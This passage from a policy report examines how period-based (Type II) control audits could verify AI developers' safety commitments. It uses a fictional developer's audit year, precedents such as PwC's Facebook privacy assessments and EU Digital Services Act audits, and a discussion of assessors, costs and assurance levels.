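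The arithmetic also doesn't cover mistakes by the auditor. As the PCAOB's *AS 2315* points out, it addresses only whether deviations are as common in the sample as in the population. Fifty-nine clean results are weak evidence that the control works if the auditor can't tell a careful review of a suspicious account from a careless one.

### Rare events

Many of the most important controls operate only a few times a year. Suppose a developer makes twelve releases in a year, and the auditor examines all of them and finds that staff followed the release process every time. The failure rate for that year is zero, with no sampling error.

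The record is much weaker evidence of how reliable the process is. If no deviation occurs in n releases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For twelve releases this is about 22%, meaning that a process that fails 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing twelve clean releases. For three releases the limit is about 63%. Bringing the limit below 5% would require 59 clean releases, which would take almost five years at twelve a year, and the process would have changed by then.

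Even these limits assume that every release has the same chance of failure. In practice, staff may learn from experience, or cut corners when a competitor is about to launch. The auditor should therefore report "twelve of twelve in 2026" as a fact about that year. Predicting the next twelve requires other evidence, such as whether the launch system blocks untested models.

The auditor should test every high-stakes event, even though some guidance allows sampling. HUD OIG suggests testing fewer than five items for populations under 20. If one of twelve releases skipped its evaluations and the auditor tested four at random, the auditor would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. That risk may be tolerable for loan files, where one bad file does little harm. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, a single failure may be the most important finding in the audit, and testing the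 other eight releases is little work by comparison.

### A worked year at an invented developer

Northmere is a fictional AI developer. Its audit covers three controls from 1 January to 31 December.

The first control operates constantly. When a classifier flags an account for possible misuse, a reviewer must read the flagged conversations and record a decision within 48 hours. The classifier's log contains 18,400 flags, which match the cases in the review system. The auditor uses a script to check the timing of all 18,400 and finds that reviewers decided 41 (0.2%) late. The script checks only timing, so the auditor also re-reviews 93 randomly chosen cases to see whether reviewers did the job properly. In one case, the reviewer had closed the file without opening the conversations.

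Under the second control, Northmere promises to finish its biological, cyber and autonomy evaluations, and to get the safety committee's approval, before any new model version reaches customers. Northmere gives the auditor a list of eleven releases, but its billing records show twelve. The missing one is a coding model released on 9 July, which the product team had labelled an update to an existing model. Staff finished its evaluations on 15 July, six days after customers started using it. The other eleven releases were in order.

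The third control is a promise to halt training if a model crosses a capability threshold. The auditor reviews the design of the halt procedure, confirms from the evaluation records that no model crossed the threshold, and lists the procedure as not tested.

| Control | Occasions | Tested | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on flagged accounts within 48 hours | 18,400 | 18,400 | 41 |
| Reading the flagged conversations | 18,400 | 93 | 1 |
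| Evaluations and approval before release | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Halting training above the threshold | 0 | None | Not applicable |

One unread case in a sample of 93 suggests that reviewers left about 200 cases unread over the year. At 95% confidence, the sample rules out a rate of 5% or more, but the rate could be just below that, or about 900 cases. Northmere's managers may find the number of cases more useful than the percentage.

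### Judging the deviations

Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can have deviations and still be effective. The auditor has to find out why each one happened, how serious it was, and whether another control covered the gap.

The auditor finds that the reviewer closed the case unread out of carelessness at the end of a shift. The auditor then checks everything else the same reviewer closed that evening and finds three more unread cases. The auditor includes those three in the report but not in the sample result, because they came from a deliberate search. The same single deviation would have been much more worrying if a manager had told reviewers to clear the queue before a busy weekend. *Sampling in Compliance Tests* distinguishes errors from irregularities for this reason, and says the auditor should think more widely about the implications of an irregularity. Northmere's auditor concludes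 that the review control worked, with a few lapses.

The July release is harder to assess. The PCAOB has auditors judge severity by whether a control could reasonably fail to prevent a problem and how large the problem could be, whether or not anything went wrong. Northmere argues that no harm resulted because the late evaluations found nothing dangerous, but on 9 July nobody knew what they would find.

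The problem arose because Northmere's launch system blocks a new model until its evaluations are complete but skips that check for updates, and the product team decides what counts as an update. The team could have used this route for any release that year. That makes the problem more serious, because it is partly a flaw in the design, and the eleven clean releases don't show that it was under control.

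Northmere also points out that its classifiers screened the coding model's traffic from the first minute. This is a compensating control, which counts only if it is precise enough to prevent the harm in question. The auditor tests the classifiers and finds that they were running but look for biological and chemical misuse, while the main worry for a coding model was help with cyberattacks. If the classifiers had covered cyberattacks well, the auditor might reasonably have listed the July release as a deviation without changing its opinion. Because they didn't, the auditor decides that the failure is material, meaning serious enough to affect the judgement of someone relying on the report.

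Another auditor might disagree, since eleven of the twelve releases were fine and the gap lasted six days. To limit such disagreements, the developer and the auditor could agree before the period starts on which controls are so important that one unmitigated deviation affects the opinion.

### The opinion

Auditors can give four kinds of opinion.

An auditor can give an unqualified, or clean, opinion even when something went wrong. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains the standard phrase "in all material respects", which leaves room for minor faults, and notes that human error can defeat any system of controls. If the July release had been in order, Northmere would have received an unqualified opinion despite its late and unread cases.

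A qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem that is material but confined to part of the subject. The term could mislead readers of a public scorecard, because "qualified" sounds like praise outside accounting.

An auditor issues an adverse opinion after concluding that the problems are both material and widespread, so the company's claims are wrong as a whole. Northmere might have received one if it had skipped the evaluations for five of its twelve releases and its reviewers had routinely closed cases without reading them.

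An auditor issues a disclaimer when it can't get enough evidence to form an opinion. If Northmere had refused to provide its billing and deployment records, the auditor couldn't have known how many releases there were and might have had to issue a disclaimer. If evidence is missing on only a single, contained matter, the auditor would usually give a qualified opinion instead.

Northmere's opinion is qualified. The main part might read:

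> Labelling a new model version an update let Northmere's product staff release it before its evaluations were complete, and they did so on 9 July. In our opinion, except for this matter, the controls we tested were suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 January to 31 December to provide reasonable assurance that Northmere kept the commitments listed in this report. No model reached the threshold at which Northmere has promised to halt training, so we reviewed only the design of that promise and give no opinion on whether Northmere would keep it.

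### Two grades on a scorecard

Most people will never read the opinion, but they may see a grade. A scorecard could present Northmere's result like this:

| Commitment | Design | Operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged accounts | Suitable | Effective | 41 of 18,400 late; 1 of 93 sampled cases unread |
| Evaluate models before release | Gap found | Failed once | 11 of 12 releases in order |
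| Halt training above the threshold | Suitable | Not tested | Never triggered |

The PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an older attestation standard, offers a precedent for grading design and operation separately. It lists engagements on design alone separately from those on design and operation. Under a single grade, a company that ignores its excellent policy could score the same as one that always follows a mediocre policy.

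A badly designed control won't achieve its purpose even if staff operate it properly, as CAS Assurance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) notes. When staff properly operate such a control, the scorecard should use "followed as written" in the operation column and reserve "effective" for controls that could achieve their purpose.

Raters must leave "not tested" out of any average. If a rater turned Northmere's operation column into a percentage, the same conduct would score 67% with the untested promise counted as a pass, 33% with it counted as a failure, and 50% with it left out. Counting untested promises as passes would most help a developer whose models were nowhere near any threshold, since most of its promises would be untested. It would be better to give the numbers of commitments tested and not tested next to the grades.

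The scorecard should also give the reason for each "not tested". The company isn't at fault if a promise never came due. If the company chose to leave a control out of the audit's scope, readers should know that. If the company couldn't produce records, the entry should instead be "no evidence", which is a criticism of the company.

Existing raters could adopt this format before any audit takes place. The Future of Life Institute could split its grade for safety frameworks in two, giving each company a design grade based on its published documents and entering "not tested" for operation. The operation column would be nearly empty for all nine companies, but readers would no longer think that a grade for a company's policy also measures whether the company follows it. The institute could fill in a few operation entries immediately, using things outsiders can count themselves, such as model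 cards.

### What to publish

Homewood and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure. They differ in what an outsider would learn about Northmere's July release.

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn about July | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Staff and managers may be more open with the reviewer | No assurance for anyone outside |
| A statement that a review took place | Nothing, or that the opinion was qualified | Little security risk | Little pressure to fix the problem |
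| A summary report | That one release went out before its evaluations were complete | Readers see the main findings | Readers may suspect selective reporting |
| A detailed report with planned follow-up | The cause, the dates and how Northmere will close the gap | The strongest pressure to comply | Redactions, delays and some security risk |

Keeping review results secret has respectable precedents. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), for example, keeps its reviews of power plants confidential, although a plant may disclose that one took place. The argument is that people are more candid if they know their mistakes won't appear in the press. There is also a legal reason for secrecy, since a report showing that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue the company for negligence.

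For an AI developer, though, a bare statement is probably the worst of the four options, because it can mislead readers in a way that publishing nothing would not. Northmere could truthfully announce that it had "completed an independent audit of its safety framework", and most readers would think it had passed.

Homewood and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is to publish a summary and share the detailed results under confidentiality agreements with large customers, industry bodies and government. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a standard report, with a summary or redacted version for the public and full copies for the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Every report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, so that readers know where to check for omissions.

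The public version should include the full opinion, the scorecard and the count behind each grade. In Northmere's case, none of this would help an attacker. The auditor could hold back the classifiers' settings, the evaluation questions, the location of the model weights, and anything that identifies a customer or an employee. It could also leave out an exploitable weakness until Northmere has fixed it, as long as the public version shows that a finding is missing. The auditor should write the summary, as often happens in finance, and confirm that the redactions don't change the overall result.

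A developer that wants a public report also has to make the claims itself, in writing. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a general standard for this kind of engagement, allows an auditor to report without a written assertion from the company, but then restricts who may use the report. Without that restriction, a developer could publicize an audit while leaving the auditor to make all the claims.

The follow-up plan should also be public. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before the review which failures would delay its next launch. Northmere might have listed pre-release evaluations as a key area where a failure would cause a delay. It would then have to hold back its next model until the launch system no longer relied on the product team to say what counts as an update, and the next year's auditor could check that it had waited.

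## What audits over a period have caught and missed

Northmere's auditor found the untested July release by checking the developer's list against its billing records. Some real auditors have tested a company's controls for years, found them effective, and missed practices that reporters later uncovered. A Type II equivalent would take a good deal of AI developers' money and staff time, so it matters how well such audits have worked and why some failed.

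### Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had misled users about who could see their data. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the assessor had to certify that the privacy controls gave reasonable assurance and "have so operated throughout the operating period". This was effectively a Type II opinion, because it covered how the controls operated over a period.

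Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which found the controls effective three times.

| Period | PwC's conclusion | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2012 to 11 February 2013 | Effective, with a caveat about device makers | Device makers could retrieve data that users thought they had kept private |
| 12 February 2013 to 11 February 2015 | Effective | Cambridge Analytica began collecting data in 2014 |
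| 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 | Effective | The collection went on into 2016, and executives knew of the misuse by December 2015 |

Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics company that worked for political campaigns, obtained Facebook users' data with the help of an app developer. EPIC, a privacy group that got PwC's assessments through freedom-of-information requests, says up to 87 million people were affected. CBS News reported that Facebook's executives learned of the misuse ten months into PwC's third assessment period and did not tell the affected users at the time. PwC's clean report is dated April 2017. The published version is heavily redacted, and CBS News could not tell from it whether anyone had told PwC about the misuse.

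PwC did substantial work. Facebook told the FTC in its cover letter (2013) that the first assessment, which covered only six months, involved fifteen weeks of work on site and more than 65 meetings. By 2015 the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to Facebook's letters to the FTC (released in 2018). PwC wrote in its 2017 assessment (released in 2018) that it tested the controls by inquiry, observation and inspection. It did not list re-performance.

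Facebook itself supplied the controls that PwC assessed. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC's opinion that the controls were effective "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC could therefore have been right about the controls while users' data was leaving through a gap that none of the 61 covered. The standard of evidence was also low. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) explains that an assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and that in practice a written policy often counted. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors checked whether new employees had attended a training session, but not whether they then followed the rules.

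### What PwC didn't see

The most serious allegation concerns how Facebook policed outside developers, who had more than 36 million apps on its platform in 2012. In the assessment reports, Facebook claimed to have controls that would detect serious misuse. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook barely screened developers before giving them data. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review what the policy said. When Facebook caught a developer breaking its rules, how severely and quickly it responded depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. The department alleged that Facebook never told its assessor about this practice.

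These are the government's allegations, and Facebook settled them before any trial. If they are accurate, Facebook withheld information that PwC needed. But an auditor can plan for a client that withholds information. PwC could have asked for a list of every case in the two years in which Facebook staff had found a developer breaking the rules, and compared it with support tickets, legal correspondence and internal messages. The list should have included Cambridge Analytica from December 2015. Sorting the cases by how much each developer was worth to Facebook would probably have revealed the uneven penalties.

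The department also alleged that Facebook's records were too poor to show where most of the data had gone, so PwC might have struggled to build the list. In that case the right result was "no evidence", and a clean opinion would have been hard to justify. Redactions hide most of what PwC did on this point, so outsiders can't tell whether PwC never asked for a list or asked and got a bad one.

Re-performance would have taken little effort. PwC could have registered a test app, requested data the app had no use for, and seen whether anyone at Facebook objected. According to the department, Facebook routinely granted such requests without checking them against its own policy.

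### What PwC did see

PwC caught one problem early, in 2013. Facebook gave phone makers special access to profile data once they had gone through a certification process. PwC tested the arrangements with Microsoft and BlackBerry's maker and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the companies followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). PwC warned that without proper monitoring, badly implemented privacy settings would be harder to spot.

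Facebook responded by changing the control to require phone manufacturers to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and found no exceptions. MLex points out that Facebook could make this change because it chose the standard for each assessment. The finding disappeared from the later reports although nobody had shown that the manufacturers were behaving better. If PwC had printed the old control beside the new one, the FTC would have had a better chance of noticing the change.

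The public learned of the caveat from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden in October 2018. By then, the FTC had held the report for more than five years.

It was also unclear which companies the assessment covered. In June 2015 the FTC wrote to ask how far PwC had covered the companies Facebook bought during the period. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed the letter on. PwC said it had left out affiliates that still operated independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself, but had tested Facebook's controls wherever those affiliates used them. In 2017 the FTC had to ask a similar question about the next assessment, although Facebook had by then added a control for assessing acquisitions. The assessment reports should have made their scope clear enough that the regulator did not need to ask.

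PwC reported in 2012 that Google had put a comprehensive privacy programme in place. The FTC still took Google to court over its compliance, after the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser.

### The same company under a stricter order

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order that changed the assessor's job (FTC, 2019). The assessor must now rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, not mainly on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must also report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovery. It would therefore have to tell the assessor about an incident like the one in December 2015, even if the assessor did not ask. The new order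 explicitly covers WhatsApp and Instagram.

The consulting firm Protiviti delivered the first assessment under these rules in July 2021, covering six months. It found "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme and concluded that "substantial additional work is required", passages the FTC later quoted (Insurance Journal, 2023). In its cover letter, Facebook accepted the report's main observations. It promised to make its privacy organization a properly independent compliance function and to have the whole company document its compliance more rigorously. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* also records the company's view that the order had produced lasting change.

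In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, citing the assessor's findings (*Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*). Meta (2024), formerly Facebook, replied that it had dealt with all the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design. In April 2026 the two sides were still in court over the FTC's proposal, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

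The new rules probably helped bring about the change from three clean opinions to a critical one, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The 2019 order demanded much more of Facebook, and Protiviti arrived while the company was still building the new programme, so there was more to find. Protiviti also knew what had happened to the last assessor. The episode does show that an outside firm can test a very large technology company over a period and report unwelcome results to a regulator that will use them.

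### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent for auditing safety duties over a period. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and comply with many narrower duties, such as handling complaints. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

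Auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, as Google (2025) explains in its audit response. They must add recommendations to any opinion other than "positive". The reports can closely resemble Type II reports. The one published by X (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and contains a management statement, the auditor's opinion, and a list of the tests with their timing and results.

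Overall results have been poor in both rounds. In the first, due in November 2024, auditors issued negative reports on 18 of 19 platforms, according to KPMG. The exception was Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second round, published at the end of 2025, covered 23 platforms. Nineteen received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. KPMG treats the remaining two, Facebook and Instagram, separately. Temu and XNXX.com should also have been in this round but had published no report by December 2025.

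The 18 negative reports in the first round were those that contained negative conclusions, and a platform could receive one for failing a fairly narrow duty. In the second round, the duty with the most negative opinions was Article 16.5, which requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about the content they reported and how they can contest the decision. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* found that 43% of reports were negative on this duty and another 19% were positive with comments.

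Auditors test duties like Article 16.5 well because each decision produces a dated notice, the platform's systems list the notices, and each notice either explains how to appeal or doesn't. Northmere's rule that reviewers must decide on flagged accounts within 48 hours has the same structure.

Results for the broad duties to assess and reduce risks to society, in Articles 34 and 35, were much better. Most first-round opinions on them were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This is partly because some of these provisions are easy to meet. Article 34(3), for example, only requires a platform to keep the documents behind its risk assessment. Auditors also judged the harder provisions mostly on process, checking that a platform had a documented way of assessing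 risks, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had policies that broadly matched the law. A platform could pass these checks even if its countermeasures did very little.

In four cases auditors gave no opinion on these duties because the European Commission was already investigating the platform for possible breaches of them. An auditor may reasonably not want to prejudge a regulator's findings, but readers got no opinion on several of the companies they had most reason to wonder about. In such a case, an AI developer's auditor could at least report the tests and results and leave out only the conclusion.

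Nobody knows yet how many problems these audits missed, because no scandal comparable to Cambridge Analytica has tested one of the positive opinions. The Commission's enforcement is also at an early stage. KPMG counted 58 requests for information, 15 of which led to investigations. The Commission had concluded only three of those investigations, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. Research on the audits has barely started. Zornetta (2026) examined the 19 first-round reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and knew of no earlier academic analysis.

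Critics have focused on the audits' method. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms defined some of the benchmarks against which auditors judged them. For example, if the law requires a prompt answer and the platform defines "prompt" as within ten days, an answer on the ninth day passes. The DSA Observatory also considers it useful that the reports disclosed these benchmarks, because readers can then object to them.

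Others worry about who does the audits. KPMG, Deloitte and EY carried out nearly all of the first round and often already had business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Two smaller firms audited one platform each. FTI Consulting audited X, the only company to receive negative opinions on the risk duties, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, the only one to receive no negative conclusions. These two results point in opposite directions, so they don't show whether large firms are more lenient.

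### Restated accounts

Financial reporting provides better figures on how often auditors of controls miss something, because companies sometimes have to correct accounts they have already published. These corrections, called restatements, often reveal that a control was weak at the time. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of American public companies must report each year on controls over financial reporting, and the auditors of larger companies give their own opinion. That opinion falls between the two SOC 2 types. The auditor tests whether controls operated, but the conclusion applies only to the last day of the financial year, so a company whose year ends in December can repair a control in November and still get a clean opinion.

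In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber examined companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed a weakness in the years they later restated, and that share fell over time. Disclosure was less likely at companies that were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. It was more likely where the auditor had put in more work.

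In a later paper, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied companies that had not disclosed their weak controls before a restatement. They found no sign that these companies, their managers or their auditors faced harsher consequences for it. After a restatement, lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had disclosed weak controls beforehand.

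The one-third figure can't be applied to audits in general, because the sample leaves out many of the audits that worked: companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it in time never had to restate. Weaknesses are also easier to see once the error is known. Still, most of the companies whose controls had failed had reported nothing wrong, even though their auditors had detailed standards, decades of practice and a regulator that inspects them, which is much more than auditors of AI safety frameworks will start with.

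### The SOC 2 market

No one could repeat that study for SOC 2, because most of the reports are confidential and companies whose controls fail don't have to publish a corrected version. A buyer who learns of a breach can reread the supplier's last report, but nobody can collect several hundred such cases. If AI developers publish their audit results and serious incidents become public, researchers could later compare the two.

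The AICPA has warned about templated reports, in which the auditor reuses the same text for different clients. Published reports show small signs of this, such as the stray Type II wording in METR's Type I report. A leftover phrase doesn't show that an auditor skipped any work, but reused text makes it harder for a reader to tell careful work from careless work, because "No exceptions noted" can appear both after a test that went perfectly and after one that nobody performed.

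Compliance automation software adds to the difficulty. It can suggest controls, draft policies and collect evidence, which saves a small company weeks of effort. But if the auditor takes evidence from the same software without checking it against another record, little independent testing remains. Delve, which sells compliance automation software, became the subject of allegations in 2026. These are not findings, but relying on a single source of evidence is a problem whether or not they are true.

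Readers can partly protect themselves by looking for details that a template can't supply, such as the number of items in each population, where the list of those items came from, and the dates of the items tested. A report on an AI developer should include all three beside every result.

### Which failures better design would prevent

| Failure | Where it happened | Would a more careful Type II design prevent it? |
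|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | PwC left out Facebook's independently run affiliates | Mostly |
| Weak criteria | Facebook replaced the control on phone makers; platforms set their own DSA benchmarks | Partly |
| Weak testing | Assessors accepted written policies as evidence | Yes |
| Dependence on the client | Facebook allegedly withheld how it treated developers who broke its rules | Partly for hidden facts, hardly at all for the auditor's incentives |

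Weak testing is the easiest problem to fix because independent lists and re-performance don't require a new law or agreement about how much risk is acceptable. They would catch many things that PwC's methods were likely to miss.

Scope is nearly as easy to manage, provided the auditor starts from a full list of the developer's models. The auditor can't examine a subsidiary if the developer refuses access, but it can disclose the refusal on the first page of its report.

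Inadequate criteria are harder to detect than changed controls. A side-by-side comparison would have shown that Facebook had changed a control, but the FTC would have needed to review whether the criteria were adequate to learn whether a phone maker's agreement to a policy was enough to protect anyone.

The auditor's dependence on the client is the weakness that careful design does least to fix. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor wants to be hired again. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and describes auditors chosen by the audited company as prone to leniency for that reason. This description is an idealized type drawn from the research literature, and the paper did not measure how well each regime worked. In the DSA audits, auditors paid by the platforms still gave nearly every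 platform a negative report, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

However, the negative opinions cluster where the law is specific. The same firms were much more lenient on the broad risk duties, where an auditor has to decide whether a company has done enough. They may simply have had less to go on, but a vague criterion also gives an auditor room to please a client. If a company evaluated eleven of its twelve releases, an auditor can't truthfully report twelve, but an auditor judging whether safeguards are "sufficient" can choose the more comfortable answer without writing anything false. Making a framework's vague promises specific would therefore limit the harm from an auditor's dependence on the client, but it wouldn't remove that dependence, and who appoints the auditor would still matter.

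One failure fits none of the four rows. PwC's 2013 caveat about phone makers was correct, and the FTC had it within months of the period's end, but the phone makers' special access was still not widely known when the New York Times reported on it in June 2018. An exception in an AI developer's report could also go unanswered unless, before the audit starts, the developer names the person who must respond to it and sets a deadline.

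## Who would carry out the audit, and how close current duties come

Northmere's auditor needed two skills that rarely go together. An accountant would know to look for a missing release in the billing records, but only someone who knows AI models could judge whether classifiers built to catch biology questions would stop a cyberattack. A developer has to find both skills in people who have no stake in the result and whom it trusts with its secrets.

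### Possible assessors

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on five criteria, three of which appear here.

| Assessor | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation organizations | High | Low | Medium |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
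| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to check lists and sample records, and they already handle secrets for banks and defence companies. But they know little about frontier AI. They also may not want the work, because the market is small compared with their usual business and the work could damage their reputation.

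AI evaluation organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous capabilities and already work with the developers. In 2025 they had few staff and no experience with compliance reviews. Money is probably less of an obstacle now for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But if a framework requires an outside evaluation before release and METR carries it out, METR would be auditing its own work, so someone else should audit that step.

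Security audit firms can try to break into a developer's systems, but they have less experience with boards and safety committees. Specialist AI audit firms mostly review companies that use AI in their products, and those clients rarely need the security a frontier developer would demand. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, but attorney-client privilege can keep their findings confidential, which suits an internal investigation better than an audit meant to reassure the public. Consulting firms can protect secrets, but they don't usually offer structured compliance reviews.

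The pressure to keep a paying client may be greatest on small auditors, for whom one AI developer could be a large share of revenue. Other business with the developer adds to this pressure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

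Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and public disclosure of financial ties. They also propose that someone other than the developer pay for the most demanding audits.

### Internal audit

A developer could also set up its own audit department. Internal auditors report to the board and can, in principle, see everything in the company at any time of year. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the department. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside provider is more independent but exposes more information. In a mixed arrangement, an in-house chief audit executive brings in specialists and decides which of them need to see the most sensitive material.

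Internal audit can't replace an outside opinion, since the public has little reason to trust a company's account of itself. It could still make a Type II audit cheaper and better. Internal auditors could observe controls that leave no record, and the outside auditor could then retest some of their work. They could also follow up on exceptions from the last report, so that a warning like PwC's about phone makers doesn't go unanswered for years.

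### A combination

The best arrangement is probably for an accounting firm to sign the opinion and hire AI evaluators and security specialists as subcontractors. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm for a company with moderate ambitions. They warn that such arrangements can blur responsibility, especially if the company contracts with each firm separately, so one lead auditor should answer for the whole report.

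The work divides fairly naturally between accountants and evaluators. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to controls on access, logging and incident response. The accountants could test those controls, along with approvals and deadlines, while the evaluators rerun the dangerous-capability tests. The lead auditor needs someone who knows enough about AI to challenge the evaluators, because otherwise the accounting firm would be signing off on work it can't judge.

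### Costs and security

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a multi-month audit with access to internal records might cost $1 million or more. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A narrower audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous auditing might cost several million dollars a year.

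Besides the fee, a company pays for the time of managers who negotiate the terms, engineers who answer questions, and lawyers who check what information leaves the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest having one person deal with the auditor, bringing in the lawyers early, and doing an internal review first so that staff can fix the obvious problems. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the audit is, so they burden small companies most.

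Security is the more serious objection. An auditor may learn where the model weights are, how the developer protects them and how its researchers train models. An auditor with several AI clients could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Companies manage similar risks during mergers by using "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could also issue auditors with monitored laptops, have them work on its premises and vet them like new employees. But if a Type II audit team splits its duties so that one person sees the billing records and another sees the list of releases, nobody may notice that the two don't match. The lead auditor needs to be able to compare them.

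Brundage and colleagues also recommend secure test environments that keep the auditor from taking data out and the developer from watching the tests, since a developer who saw the questions could prepare for them next time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

Brundage and colleagues say that when a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. Without such a rule, a developer could keep its worst records out of the audit by calling them too sensitive.

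### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits also differ in how much evidence the auditor sees and how hard the auditor would be to deceive. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, company statements, some internal documents | Capability tests, limited attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
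| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, compute records, decision records, staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's evaluations, extensive attacks on safeguards, review of release checklists and escalation logs | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
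| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights, training data and physical sites | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

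The AALs describe the depth and reliability of the evidence, while the SOC 2 types differ in whether the auditor tested the controls' operation over a period. AAL-1 and AAL-2 therefore do not correspond to Type I and Type II. SOC 2 auditors give reasonable assurance in both types of report, so moving from Type I to Type II changes what they claim more than how confident they are in the claim.

The durations in the table can also mislead, because they measure how long the auditors work, not the period their conclusions cover. A team could spend six months examining one release and learn nothing about the other eleven, while another could spend three weeks on a full year of personnel records and reach a sound Type II conclusion about the control for removing departing employees' access.

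A whole safety framework is much harder to test, and AAL-2 is the first level that could support a Type II conclusion about one. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and can't detect the gaps between documents and practice that a Type II auditor looks for. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can read the decision records to see who approved a release and when, and they check that the model they test is the one customers use. They also work for months, so they have time to follow up when two records disagree.

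An audit can reach AAL-2 without being a Type II audit. In an example AAL-2 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release process "for this deployment". A Type II auditor would have to confirm this for every release in a stated period, or list the exceptions.

An AAL-2 auditor also can't rule out hidden models. Northmere's auditor found the undeclared release because customers had paid for it. If Northmere had used the model only internally and deliberately kept it out of its records, the auditor would probably have needed AAL-3 access to find it. A Type II report at AAL-2 should therefore state that its list of models depends partly on the developer's honesty.

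### Laws without an outside audit
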